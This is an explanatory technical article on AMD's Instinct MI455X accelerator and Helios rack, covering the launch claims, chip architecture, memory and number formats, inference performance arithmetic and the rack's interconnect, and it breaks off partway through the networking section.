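# AMD's Instinct MI455X and Helios rack: the July 2026 launch

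## What AMD announced in July 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American chip designer that competes with Nvidia in accelerators, the chips that do the large parallel calculations of AI models. On 23 July 2026, at its Advancing AI conference in San Francisco, AMD launched the Instinct MI455X accelerator and Helios, a liquid-cooled rack that joins 72 MI455X chips, 18 server processors and their networking into one machine. AMD's earlier Instinct accelerators worked in groups of eight inside a server. Nvidia already sold whole racks, and Helios competes with Nvidia's newest, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

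The rack headed a longer list. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the launch release, the company also introduced:

- the sixth generation of its Epyc server processors, code-named Venice
- the Instinct MI430X, a sister chip for scientific computing, and the MI350P, a card for existing servers
- ROCm.ai, a set of tools that lets coding agents such as Claude and Codex write and tune software for AMD's chips
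- a robotics platform under the Kria name, with new Ryzen embedded processors

AMD calls all this an "open, full-stack" platform. Full-stack means that one company supplies the accelerators, processors, network chips and software, as Nvidia does. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data-center GPU business, described Helios to ITPro, in *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026), as a move to a rack "where we provide all the components". A customer who buys everything from AMD depends on AMD, which is in tension with "open". AMD says the platform is open because the rack, the links and the software follow published standards or open-source licenses, so other firms can build to them. AMD's product page, *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, calls Helios "a reference design, not a product for sale", and server makers build and sell their own versions.

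"Helios is in full production," chief executive Lisa Su told the audience, according to The Straits Times in *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). She added that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter, and TechFinitive's *AMD’s Dr Lise Su announces strong demand for Helios as production begins* (2026) reports that she described a ramp into the fourth. The system was therefore in production on launch day but not yet shipping in volume. OpenAI, one of several large AI companies with a contract for the hardware, had been testing a pre-production rack for some months. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described a slow production ramp, while Su said in November that volume shipments had begun in the third quarter, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*.

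AMD had been showing Helios for a year before the launch:

- 12 June 2025: AMD (2025) previewed Helios at the previous Advancing AI conference, with performance projections for a chip it had yet to release.
- 5 January 2026: at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, AMD (2026) presented the full MI400 family, to which the MI455X belongs, and gave an early look at the rack. The family then included an eight-GPU option, the MI440X, for companies that wanted to keep their existing data centers.
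- June 2026: server makers, Supermicro (2026) among them, brought Helios hardware to the Computex show in Taipei. AMD had already displayed a rack at an industry summit in 2025, as Tom's Hardware (2025) reported.
- 23 July 2026: AMD launched the system.

In June 2025, AMD specified 19.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for each chip, according to CRN's *AMD Packs 432 GB Of HBM4 Into Instinct MI400 GPUs*. By launch, AMD had raised the figure to 23.3. Articles that give the rack's memory bandwidth as 1.4 petabytes a second, instead of AMD's current figure of 1.7, are using the June 2025 specification.

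### Processors, memory and number formats

The MI455X is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip originally made for computer graphics that does thousands of similar calculations at once. A central processing unit (CPU) has fewer, more flexible cores and suits programs that branch and wait. Each Venice CPU in Helios hosts four GPUs, preparing their data and starting their work, ideally without leaving them idle. CPUs, usually in other servers, also do the work when an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) runs code or queries a database, as Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) explains.

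High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the GPU in the same package. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, one generation of this memory. Capacity determines how much data the memory can hold, and bandwidth determines how fast the GPU can read it. At 23.3 terabytes a second, the MI455X needs about 19 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. This delay matters because a model generating text rereads much of what it has in memory for every word.

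Most of what is stored there is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Engineers long stored each weight in 16 bits. FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats of 8 and 4 bits, which take less memory and allow faster arithmetic but lose some accuracy. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so practical FP4 formats group numbers into small blocks that share a scale factor. MXFP4, an open standard that AMD uses, has one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 has one for every 16, with finer steps between possible scales.

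Chip makers measure speed in petaflops (10^15 calculations a second) and exaflops (a thousand petaflops). AMD lists the MI455X at 20.1 petaflops in the 8-bit format FP8 and about twice that, 40.3, in the 4-bit format MXFP4. At the MXFP4 rate, the rack's 72 chips total the 2.9 exaflops that AMD advertises.

### Prefill, decode and interactivity

Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Su said it accounts for roughly 60% of AI computing capacity, according to Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs* (2026). Most of AMD's performance claims are about inference.

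Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the system splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in parallel. It computes a set of intermediate values for each token and stores them in the key-value cache. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, reading the cache and the model's weights again at each step. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic with each weight it reads, so the GPU's computing speed usually limits it. Decode does little arithmetic with the data it reads, and *ThAME* (2026), a paper on accelerator design, describes memory bandwidth saturating while the arithmetic units sit idle. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that, for the Qwen3 model, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per calculation as prefill.

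The rule has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found that prefill becomes more sensitive to memory bandwidth when prompts are very short (64 tokens, say) or very long, and that decode becomes more limited by computing power when the system serves many users at once. Because the two phases benefit from different hardware, some operators run them on separate groups of GPUs, an arrangement called disaggregated inference.

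The main way to make decode more efficient is to serve users together in a batch. The system fetches each weight once and applies it to the next token of every user in the batch. A bigger batch yields more tokens in total, but each step takes longer, so each user waits longer for the next token. Interactivity is the speed each user gets, measured in tokens per second per user. It trades off against throughput, the total output of the system or of each GPU.

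Definitions of output speed differ a little. Suppose a user waits two seconds for the first token and then receives 1,000 tokens in eight seconds. The usual measure excludes the first two seconds and gives 125 tokens a second. An experimental measure in SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* divides the 1,000 tokens by all ten seconds and gives 100.

A throughput claim means little without the interactivity level, or speed per user, at which it applies. AMD says the MI455X delivers 34 times the token throughput of its predecessor, the MI355X. XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* gives the full range as 4 to 34 times, with the highest ratios at high speeds per user. The ratio can grow very large at a speed the older chip can barely reach, so 34 is a poor guide to what an operator would gain at ordinary settings.

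### Why the machine grew from a server to a rack

ServeTheHome's *AMD Advancing AI 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026) paraphrases Su as telling the conference that frontier models now require rack-scale systems. Some arithmetic shows how far that is true.

A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes to store them at 4 bits each, or about 530 with the scale factors of MXFP4. AMD used one such model, Kimi K2 Thinking, for its comparison with Nvidia. This open model from the Chinese company Moonshot has a trillion weights, stored largely as 4-bit integers, and is a 594-gigabyte download, according to the programmer Simon Willison. One MI455X cannot hold it because the chip has only 432 gigabytes of memory.

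Serving users also takes working memory, mainly for the key-value cache. For BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion weights in 16 bits, *SPAD* calculated that eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs would have room for about 66,000 tokens after loading the weights, enough for two users with long documents. Newer models have far more compact caches, but prompts have grown longer.

Eight MI455X chips would have about 3.5 terabytes of memory combined, several times what the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking occupy. Memory capacity therefore explains why the model needs more than one GPU, but not why a Helios rack has 72.

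The better explanation lies in how mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2 Thinking work. They consist largely of many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2 Thinking uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but much less memory traffic, because in a large batch different users' tokens go to different experts, so the system reads nearly all the weights at every step. If the weights are spread over eight GPUs, each GPU reads 62.5 gigabytes per step, which takes 2.7 milliseconds at full bandwidth. With 72 GPUs, each reads 7 gigabytes, which takes 0.3 milliseconds.

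The batch also has to be very large. At its peak rates, the MI455X can do about 1,700 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight needs a multiplication and an addition per token, which makes four calculations. To keep the arithmetic units busy, every weight fetched must therefore serve about 430 tokens. But the average weight in Kimi K2 Thinking is used for only one token in 31, so the system would need over 13,000 answers in progress at once. That is nearly 1,700 per GPU on eight GPUs, or fewer than 200 per GPU on 72, and each answer has its own cache to store and read. These figures are idealized and leave out cache traffic and the network. They are consistent with *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), which argues that mixture-of-experts models make decode far less efficient and that only the largest operators have enough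 simultaneous users to recover the lost efficiency.

When the experts are spread across GPUs, a token's data must travel to whichever GPUs hold its experts and back, in layer after layer of the model. These messages are small and frequent, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) points out that network delay matters more than bandwidth for such traffic. In a cluster of eight-GPU servers, much of this traffic would have to travel between servers over a slower network. A rack like Helios connects all 72 GPUs with fast links.

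In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026), AMD itself said the benefit of large groups of linked GPUs is limited to low interactivity, where batches are big. This position was convenient for AMD, which was still comparing the MI355X with Nvidia's racks, but the arithmetic above leads to the same conclusion.

The fast links inside the rack form the scale-up network, which lets each GPU directly read and write the memory of any other GPU in the rack. The scale-out network joins racks into a cluster by passing messages through network cards. In a July 2026 brochure, AMD (2026) lists up to 260 terabytes a second of scale-up bandwidth for Helios and up to 43 terabytes a second of scale-out bandwidth. The rack's HBM provides about 1,700 terabytes a second, so bandwidth falls by roughly a factor of six at each step away from the chip.

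It is unclear from the brochure whether these bandwidth figures are one-way or bidirectional. Bidirectional bandwidth adds the two directions together, so it is twice the one-way figure. AMD's scale-out figure of 43 terabytes a second is probably bidirectional. CRN reported 300 gigabytes a second per GPU in 2025, which comes to 21.6 terabytes a second for 72 GPUs, about half of AMD's figure.

### Four grades of evidence

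Numbers about Helios come from four kinds of source, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

A *peak specification* is a figure calculated from the design, for example by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by their clock speed. The 2.9 exaflops figure is one example. Peak figures are easy to check and give an upper limit on performance, but a real workload can perform far below that limit, as the decode example shows.

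A *company model* is the manufacturer's estimate of how a workload would run. AMD's main commercial claim, up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the Vera Rubin NVL72, is based on one. According to the footnotes to the launch release and to the Helios announcement by AMD (2026), the company modeled its own rack running Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens in and 8,000 out, and compared it with published figures for Nvidia's rack that were also modeled. It then applied its own projection of hourly GPU prices. Errors in either the throughput or the prices could make the 30% wrong, and the footnotes don't show how much each contributes to it. Projections for unreleased chips, like those of June 2025, are also company models.

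A *company measurement* comes from real hardware in the manufacturer's own laboratory, with a workload and settings the manufacturer chooses. The 34-fold gain over the MI355X mostly qualifies, although AMD cites "measurements and calculations" in its footnote without separating the two.

An *outside measurement* comes from someone who doesn't sell the product. The best-known series for inference is SemiAnalysis's InferenceX, although vendors help with it. SemiAnalysis thanks Nvidia for access to close to 1,000 GPUs. The results can favor either AMD or Nvidia. In the GLM 5.3 comparison, AMD's older MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack on performance per dollar over part of the interactivity range. The comparisons between Helios and Vera Rubin at the July launch were AMD's own, as Fierce Network cautioned.

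## How the MI455X chip is built and how it computes

AMD sells the MI455X as a single GPU, but the package holds 12 pieces of logic silicon, called dies, and 12 stacks of memory. It has 320 billion transistors, 72% more than the MI355X, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026). AMD could not have made the logic as one die because the machines that print chips expose an area of only about 26 by 33 millimeters at a time. The logic covers 3,470 square millimeters, about four times that area, according to SemiAnalysis's *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026).

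There are three types of logic die:

- Eight accelerator complex dies (XCDs) do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on its 2-nanometer process.
- Two fabric and cache dies (FCDs) hold a large cache and the memory controllers, and pass data between the XCDs.
- Two input/output dies (IODs) connect the package to the host processor, the network cards and the scale-up links to other GPUs.

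TSMC makes the FCDs and IODs on a 3-nanometer process. They contain circuits that gain little from the densest manufacturing, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, so AMD uses the newest process only where it helps. Competing accelerators are still made entirely on 3-nanometer processes, according to Shan and colleagues. AMD switches off two of the 34 processors on each XCD, so a die with a small defect is still usable. This leaves the chip with 256 working processors.

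### Hybrid bonding and CoWoS-L

Four XCDs sit on top of each FCD, attached by hybrid bonding. Conventional stacking connects two dies through tiny balls of solder. In hybrid bonding, the manufacturer polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, lines up their copper pads, and fuses the pads directly. Without solder, the pads can sit much closer together, so more wires cross each square millimeter, and each bit travels a shorter distance and uses less energy. The MI455X needs this density because its XCDs no longer have their own L2 cache and instead use the cache in the FCD below, which delivers up to 27 terabytes a second.

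CoWoS-L connects the two FCDs, which sit side by side, to each other, to the IODs and to the memory. CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", and the L refers to small silicon bridges under the edges of neighboring dies. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, so 12 stacks have 24,576, far too many for an ordinary circuit board. The bridges provide very fine wiring where two dies meet, and cheaper material fills the rest of the base. The link between the two FCDs carries about 14 terabytes a second, both directions combined, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026).

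Twelve stacks fit because AMD lengthened the dies that face them. Shan and colleagues report that the edge is 32 millimeters long, enough for three stacks, while the older MI300X's 29-millimeter edge was too short. They also believe the bridges contain active circuits that refresh signals along the way, which would be a first for a shipping chip. They infer this from a test chip with the same die arrangement as the MI455X, which TSMC showed at a conference.

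### From memory to the arithmetic units

A weight starts in HBM and usually passes through the L2 cache in an FCD, then the local data store inside one of the 256 processors, before it reaches the registers that feed the arithmetic units.

The L2 cache replaces two layers of the older design. In the MI355X, each compute die had 4 megabytes of L2, backed by a 256-megabyte Infinity Cache in the base dies. AMD removed the small caches and made the large one, now 192 megabytes, the new L2. Total capacity across these layers fell from 288 megabytes to 192. AMD's white paper on CDNA 5, the architecture of the MI455X, describes an expansion from 32 megabytes to 192, but it counts only the layers named L2. The cache's peak bandwidth roughly tripled to 54 terabytes a second, and programmers have one layer fewer to manage. Shan and colleagues say that managing the delays of the different layers had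 long been a problem for people who write code for AMD's GPUs.

The new L2 also comes in two isolated halves. A processor above one FCD cannot read the cache in the other, although this was possible in the MI355X. Chips and Cheese explains that AMD wanted faster atomic operations (updates that must finish without interference from another processor) and to avoid flushing caches between programs. Either half can hold data from any memory address, so when processors on both sides use the same weights, each half stores its own copy. For data that the whole chip shares, the useful capacity is closer to 96 megabytes.

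The smaller cache hardly matters in decode. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, takes up about 7 gigabytes on each GPU when its weights are split across a full rack. Neither a 192-megabyte cache nor a 288-megabyte one could hold those weights, so the chip has to read them from HBM again for each token. A cache helps more in prefill, where many processors need the same data at nearly the same moment.

The local data store, or LDS, is a scratchpad. A cache decides automatically what to keep, while the programmer decides what goes into the LDS. CDNA 5 doubles it to 320 kilobytes per processor and puts a 64-kilobyte cache beside it. (ServeTheHome counts the 64 kilobytes as part of the 320, but AMD's white paper lists them separately.)

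On the MI355X, a program fills the LDS with many small load instructions, each moving at most 128 bits per thread. The Tensor Data Mover replaces them with a single request. The program describes a block of data by its address, shape and layout, in up to five dimensions. The mover calculates the individual addresses, checks that they stay within bounds, and copies the block from memory to the LDS without using registers. Meanwhile, the processor can compute on earlier data.

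Multicast reads let several processors share data fetched once from the L2, instead of each fetching its own copy. This helps when processors multiply two matrices, A and B, because many of them need the same rows of A to compute their parts of the result. One instruction fetches the rows, and a circuit called the broadcast arbitrator delivers them to every LDS that needs them. AMD describes this as up to four times the bandwidth. Chips and Cheese points out that the copying happens after the L2, so neither the L2 nor HBM becomes faster. Multicast therefore doesn't speed up reads of data that only one processor needs, which in decode includes much of the key-value cache.

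### The workgroup processor and 32-thread waves

AMD calls each of the 256 processors a workgroup processor, or WGP. The MI355X also had 256, which AMD called compute units, so the gain in speed comes from what is inside each processor. Each WGP has four vector units, which apply one instruction to 32 numbers at once, and four matrix units, which multiply small blocks of numbers. The matrix units do most of the arithmetic in a language model, while the vector units handle the steps between matrix multiplications, such as softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions.

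A GPU program divides its work among threads, which the hardware runs in bundles called waves. All the threads in a wave execute the same instruction together. In earlier Instinct chips, a wave had 64 threads but a vector unit had 16 lanes, so every instruction took four clock cycles. This design came from Graphics Core Next, a graphics architecture AMD introduced in 2012. CDNA 5 has 32-thread waves and 32-lane vector units, so each unit can start a new wave instruction every cycle.

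Doubling the lanes doubles the vector throughput. When threads in a wave take different branches of the program, the unit has to run both branches, with some lanes idle each time. Smaller waves waste less work because fewer threads are left waiting. Each thread can also address up to 1,024 registers, four times as many as before. But a wave that uses all 1,024 needs 128 kilobytes (1,024 registers × 32 threads × 4 bytes), which is the whole register file of its vector unit, so no second wave can run on that unit while the first waits for memory.

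The change creates a lot of work for programmers. A kernel, the small program that performs one operation on the GPU, assigns each thread its own part of a block of data, so a kernel tuned for 64 threads needs a new layout for 32. Before the launch, Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves* examined AMD's compiler code and concluded that the chip runs only 32-thread waves and that programmers would have to re-evaluate many kernels. ServeTheHome reports that AMD supports 64-thread waves through emulation, which may keep old code running but is unlikely to make it fast. The matrix instructions are different too. Shan and colleagues describe the chip's instruction set as completely different from the MI355X's, so AMD has to write and test separate kernels for the two generations. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, stays close to its predecessor.

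AMD says applications can use the new hardware "without requiring application-specific optimizations". This may be true for a company that runs a popular model through a standard framework, once AMD's libraries support it well. But someone still has to write those libraries, and AMD's engineers have described how much work a single kernel can take.

Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Attention Decode on AMD MI450 GPUs*, built a kernel for attention, the step in which the model compares a new token with all earlier ones by reading the key-value cache. (MI450 is the engineers' name for this generation of chips, while the MI450X, which AMD announced in November, is a particular product.) In their simplified timing model, a block of cached data takes about 1,000 clock cycles to arrive from memory but only 320 to process. If the kernel requests each block one step ahead, the arithmetic units wait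 680 cycles for it. Requesting blocks two steps ahead cuts the wait to 360 cycles but requires room in the LDS for a third block, which is one practical use for its larger size.

The engineers also had to find work for all 256 processors. In one of their tests, 64 users each had one set of keys and values, which made only 64 independent pieces of work. The kernel therefore splits each user's cache among several processors and merges their partial results. CDNA 5 lets a cluster of processors synchronize, so a single kernel can do both steps.

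The finished kernel moved up to 17.1 terabytes a second, which is 85% of the 20 terabytes a second that a simple read test achieved on the same machine, but only 73% of the advertised 23.3. This is a company measurement of one operation, though a good result for such early software. It's unclear how much of the shortfall from the advertised rate is due to the test machine, since the guide still lists the older rating of 19.6.

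### Where the peak figures come from

AMD's headline figure for FP4 is the product of three numbers. Each WGP can do 65,536 operations per clock cycle, according to Chips and Cheese, there are 256 WGPs, and the maximum clock speed is 2.4 gigahertz:

65,536 × 256 × 2.4 billion = 40.3 × 10^15 operations a second, or 40.3 petaflops

An "operation" here is one multiplication or one addition. Chips and Cheese lists each matrix unit at 8,192 operations per cycle, which gives only half the total for four units. The numbers match if each of the 8,192 is a multiplication followed by an addition, which counts as two operations.

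The attention guide by Zhao and colleagues provides a separate check on the FP8 figure. It lists an instruction that multiplies a 16 × 128 block of numbers by a 128 × 16 block in eight cycles. That is 16 × 16 × 128 multiply-adds, or 65,536 operations, so each matrix unit does 8,192 FP8 operations per cycle. With four units in each of 256 WGPs, the total is 20.1 petaflops, matching AMD's figure.

Both results assume the maximum clock speed and full use of every matrix unit on every cycle. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD acknowledged in a briefing that actual performance is likely to be much lower.

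Memory bandwidth is a similar product. There are 12 stacks with 2,048 data wires each, and every wire carries about 7.6 gigabits a second:

12 × 2,048 × 7.6 gigabits = 187 terabits a second, or 23.3 terabytes a second

The 19.6 terabytes a second that AMD specified in 2025 works out to 6.4 gigabits a second per wire. AMD therefore raised the bandwidth by running the same number of wires almost 20% faster. Its HBM4 still runs much slower than Nvidia needs for its eight-stack Rubin, so AMD can use lower-grade memory.

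The table compares the MI455X with the MI355X, using peak specifications from AMD, Tom's Hardware, XPU.pub and ServeTheHome. The operations per byte are calculated from the other rows.

| | MI355X | MI455X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic | 10.1 petaflops | 40.3 petaflops | 4× |
| FP8 arithmetic | 5.0 petaflops | 20.1 petaflops | 4× |
| FP6 arithmetic | 10 petaflops | 20.1 petaflops | 2× |
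| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 2.5 petaflops | 5.0 petaflops | 2× |
| 32-bit vector arithmetic | 157 teraflops | 315 teraflops | 2× |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 432 GB | 1.5× |
| HBM bandwidth | 8.0 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 2.9× |
| L2 and Infinity Cache | 288 MB | 192 MB | 0.67× |
| LDS per processor | 160 KB | 320 KB | 2× |
| Scale-up bandwidth, bidirectional | 1.07 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3.4× |
| FP4 operations per byte of HBM traffic | about 1,260 | about 1,730 | 1.4× |

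Tom's Hardware lists 10 petaflops of FP8 for the MI355X. The table uses 5.0 because AMD claims a fourfold increase, which is inconsistent with the higher figure.

The last row shows how much arithmetic the chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one byte. ServeTheHome writes that bandwidth per calculation went up in this generation, which would be unusual. This is correct for 16-bit numbers, for which the chip now needs about 216 operations per byte to stay busy, down from about 310. But bandwidth per calculation fell for FP4 and FP8, the formats that matter most for AMD's inference claims, because arithmetic grew fourfold and bandwidth only 2.9-fold.

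Decode therefore remains limited by memory, and in FP4 the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth is wider than on the MI355X. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the MI355X had to use each 4-bit weight it fetched for about 315 tokens, while the MI455X has to use each one for about 430. Operations limited by HBM bandwidth can run at most 2.9 times as fast on the new chip, and those limited by FP4 or FP8 arithmetic at most four times as fast, so the peak figures of a single chip cannot explain AMD's claim of 34 times the throughput.

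Larger batches don't help with attention, because each user has a separate key-value cache. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, either 32 or 64 attention heads (parallel comparisons within the model) share each cached byte, which amounts to 64 or 128 operations per byte. With FP8 data, the MI455X needs about 860 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy, so even a perfect kernel would leave at least 85% of their capacity unused during attention.

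### MXFP4, NVFP4 and the evidence for both

AMD quotes its peak of 40.3 petaflops for MXFP4, while many new open models come in Nvidia's NVFP4. Both formats store each number in the same four bits, which can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. They differ in their scale factors. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Serving NVFP4 Models on AMD Instinct™ MI350X/MI355X Accelerators*, set out the differences:

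| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale of each block | 8 bits, powers of two only (E8M0) | 8 bits, with fractional steps (E4M3) |
| Additional scale for the whole tensor | none | 32 bits |
| Storage per number, including block scales | 4.25 bits | 4.5 bits |

In a name such as E4M3, the 4 is the number of exponent bits, which set the range, and the 3 is the number of mantissa bits, which set the precision. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights.

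A fractional scale can reduce rounding error. Suppose the largest number in a block is 7. With a scale of 1, MXFP4 stores it as 6, the largest value available. With a scale of 2, the number becomes 3.5, which rounds to 3 or 4 and comes back as 6 or 8. The error is 1 in every case, or about 14%. NVFP4 allows a scale of 1.125, so the number is stored as 6 and comes back as 6.75, an error of less than 4%. NVFP4's smaller blocks also reduce error, because one unusually large number makes the scale too coarse for 15 neighbors instead of 31.

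NVFP4 is clearly more precise than MXFP4, but its advantage in a model's answers looks small, at least in AMD's own measurements. Zeng and colleagues at AMD converted NVFP4 models to MXFP4 for the MI355X, which cannot compute in NVFP4 directly. For the weights they analyzed, the conversion roughly doubled the noise in the output of a matrix multiplication. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the converted models kept between 98.7% and 100.7% of the scores of the original, higher-precision models. On harder science and math questions, they did about as well as an emulated NVFP4 version. But changing only the random seed moved scores on these harder tests by 5 to 10%, so a loss of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

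The MI455X should not need this conversion. In August 2025, Mekhanoshin (2025), in *[AMDGPU] gfx1250 v_wmma_ld_scale instructions (#152010)*, added the chip's scaled matrix instructions to LLVM, an open-source compiler project. (gfx1250 is the chip's name in AMD's software.) The instructions accept scales in E8, which MXFP4 uses, E4M3, which NVFP4 uses, and E5M3. Each instruction covers 128 numbers along the dimension that the blocks divide. The version that takes 32 bits of scales has four 8-bit scales, one for every 32 numbers, which matches MXFP4's block size. The 64-bit version has eight, one for every 16 numbers, which matches NVFP4's.

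Shan and colleagues found further evidence in AITER, AMD's library of AI kernels, which already contained an NVFP4 matrix multiplication compiled for gfx1250 and code to select it. AMD confirms the 16-number blocks and the fractional scale in its white paper, although it describes the fractional scale as an option for MXFP4. The remaining part of NVFP4, the 32-bit scale for a whole tensor, needs no special hardware because software can apply it to the finished result. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the chip can compute in NVFP4 directly. They don't establish how fast it does so, since the white paper gives a peak rate only for MXFP4.

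The third format, E5M3, extends the range of NVFP4's E4M3 scales by using the sign bit, which E4M3 wastes because a scale is never negative. The smallest scale above zero falls from 2^-9 to 2^-17. Shan and colleagues, citing a January 2026 arXiv preprint, describe E5M3 as a proposed alternative to the extra scale that NVFP4 applies to the whole tensor. To set that extra scale, software normally has to find the largest value in a tensor before it can convert any of it. A block scale with enough range would remove this step, which would be convenient for data that changes with every request. AMD says in a technical blog that E5M3 "improves accuracy in real workloads" but gives no measurements. The format's value will depend on whether developers release models that use it.

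### How close CDNA 5 comes to Nvidia's designs

Many of these changes bring AMD's design closer to Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues even call the instruction set a clone of the one in Hopper, Nvidia's 2022 architecture, and XPU.pub makes a similar case feature by feature. The 32-thread wave is the same size as Nvidia's "warp". The Tensor Data Mover does the same job as Nvidia's Tensor Memory Accelerator, and Hopper already had multicast reads and clusters of cooperating processors. The simpler cache hierarchy and the fractional scales also follow Nvidia's approach.

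"Clone" is too strong, though, because AMD's gaming GPUs have had 32-thread waves since 2019, and much of CDNA 5 comes from them. Chips and Cheese also found a feature that notifies a wave when a particular line of the L2 cache changes, which has no direct Nvidia equivalent. A program written for an Nvidia GPU still needs translation and tuning before it runs well on the MI455X. But a programmer who has organized a kernel around groups of 32 threads and bulk copies into local memory can keep that structure on the MI455X, while more of it would have to change on the MI355X.

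AMD still trails Nvidia in the size of the blocks its matrix instructions produce. They are mostly 16 by 16 numbers, while Nvidia has made its blocks larger with every generation. In Blackwell, the architecture before Rubin, two processors can work on one block together. The hardware uses each input number 16 times after reading it for a 16-by-16 result, but would use it 128 times for a 128-by-128 result, which would need far less traffic between local memory and the matrix units. LLVM's *[mlir][AMDGPU] Add scaled wmma ops for gfx1250 (PR #169854)* lists a 32-by-16 shape for FP4, a modest increase. Shan and colleagues think the larger LDS and register allowance may partly make up for the small blocks, but they present this as a theory.

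Rubin also has a 3-bit mode that the MI455X lacks. It stores weights as 3-bit codes and looks up their full values inside the matrix units, so it reads a quarter less data than with 4-bit weights. AMD's nearest equivalent is a 4-bit lookup instruction, which according to AMD runs on the vector units and expands the codes just before the multiplication. Developers can choose which 16 values the codes stand for, but the chip still fetches four bits per weight. If 3-bit models prove accurate enough to be useful, the MI455X would be at the greatest disadvantage in decode, where memory traffic limits speed.

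### Power and the other MI400 chips

AMD has not published a power rating for the MI455X. ServeTheHome estimates that it uses more than 2 kilowatts, based on a Helios rack that draws more than 245 kilowatts. The MI355X uses up to 1.4 kilowatts. Dividing 245 kilowatts by the rack's 72 GPUs gives 3.4 kilowatts per GPU, but this includes a share of the power for processors, switches and other equipment, so the chip itself must use less if the rack total is right.

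Without a power rating, nobody outside AMD can properly check its claim of better energy efficiency. The comparison also depends on the number format. At peak FP4 rates, the MI455X does four times the work of the MI355X, so it would be more efficient at any rating below 5.6 kilowatts. For 16-bit arithmetic it does only twice the work, so the advantage disappears at 2.8 kilowatts, which is within the plausible range.

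The MI430X, one of several chips related to the MI455X, is for scientific computing, where simulations often need 64-bit numbers to keep rounding errors from building up. GamesBeat's *AMD unveils Instinct MI430X GPU for AI supercomputing* reports that AMD rates it at 288 teraflops in that format, with the same 432 gigabytes of memory and 23.3 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth as the MI455X. The compiler code that Chips and Cheese examined reserves 64-bit matrix instructions for the MI430X. TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* reports that customers cannot buy it until 2027.

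It is less clear where the MI440X, the eight-GPU option from January, fits in the MI400 family, because AMD's July launch announcement described the family as the MI455X and the MI430X (AMD, 2026).

In November 2026 AMD added the MI450X, a version with less memory for Helios racks. *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (ServerNews, 2026) describes it as another memory option that lets customers match a rack to their workload. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) says it "trims memory, keeps Helios throughput". AMD could have kept the throughput by using shorter memory stacks, because 12 shorter stacks have as many data wires as 12 tall ones. Removing whole stacks would reduce bandwidth as well as capacity, unless the remaining ones ran faster. Meta's custom version of the MI455X does have half the stacks, along with half the compute dies.

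A customer running Kimi K2 Thinking on a full rack would probably still have enough memory for the weights. But there would be less room for key-value caches, so the rack could serve fewer long conversations at once, which would also limit the size of its decode batches.

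## How 72 GPUs are linked: UALink over Ethernet

A model spread over 72 GPUs runs well only if each GPU can reach the others' memory quickly. The scale-up network lets a program on one GPU read and write another GPU's memory with ordinary load and store instructions instead of messages. AMD describes a Helios rack's HBM as "a single load-store domain".

The GPUs share addresses, but access speed depends on where the data is. An MI455X reads its own HBM at up to 23.3 terabytes a second and can receive at most 1.8 terabytes a second from the rest of the rack, about a thirteenth as much, so software still has to keep data close to the GPU that uses it most. Delay matters too, because a processor that loads a remote value may sit idle until it arrives.

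### Why the earlier mesh stopped at eight GPUs

In AMD's eight-GPU MI355X servers, each GPU links directly to the other seven, without a switch. The links use Infinity Fabric, AMD's own protocol for connecting chips. Wiring 72 GPUs this way would take 71 links per GPU and 2,556 connections in all, compared with 28 in the eight-GPU server.

A mesh also divides each GPU's bandwidth among its neighbors. Each MI355X link carries 153 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, so the seven together provide 1.07 terabytes a second. But only one link joins any two GPUs, so a GPU reading data from just one neighbor can use only a seventh of its bandwidth on the direct route. Even with the MI455X's 36 links, a mesh would connect each GPU directly to only 36 of the other 71 in the rack, at 100 gigabytes a second each.

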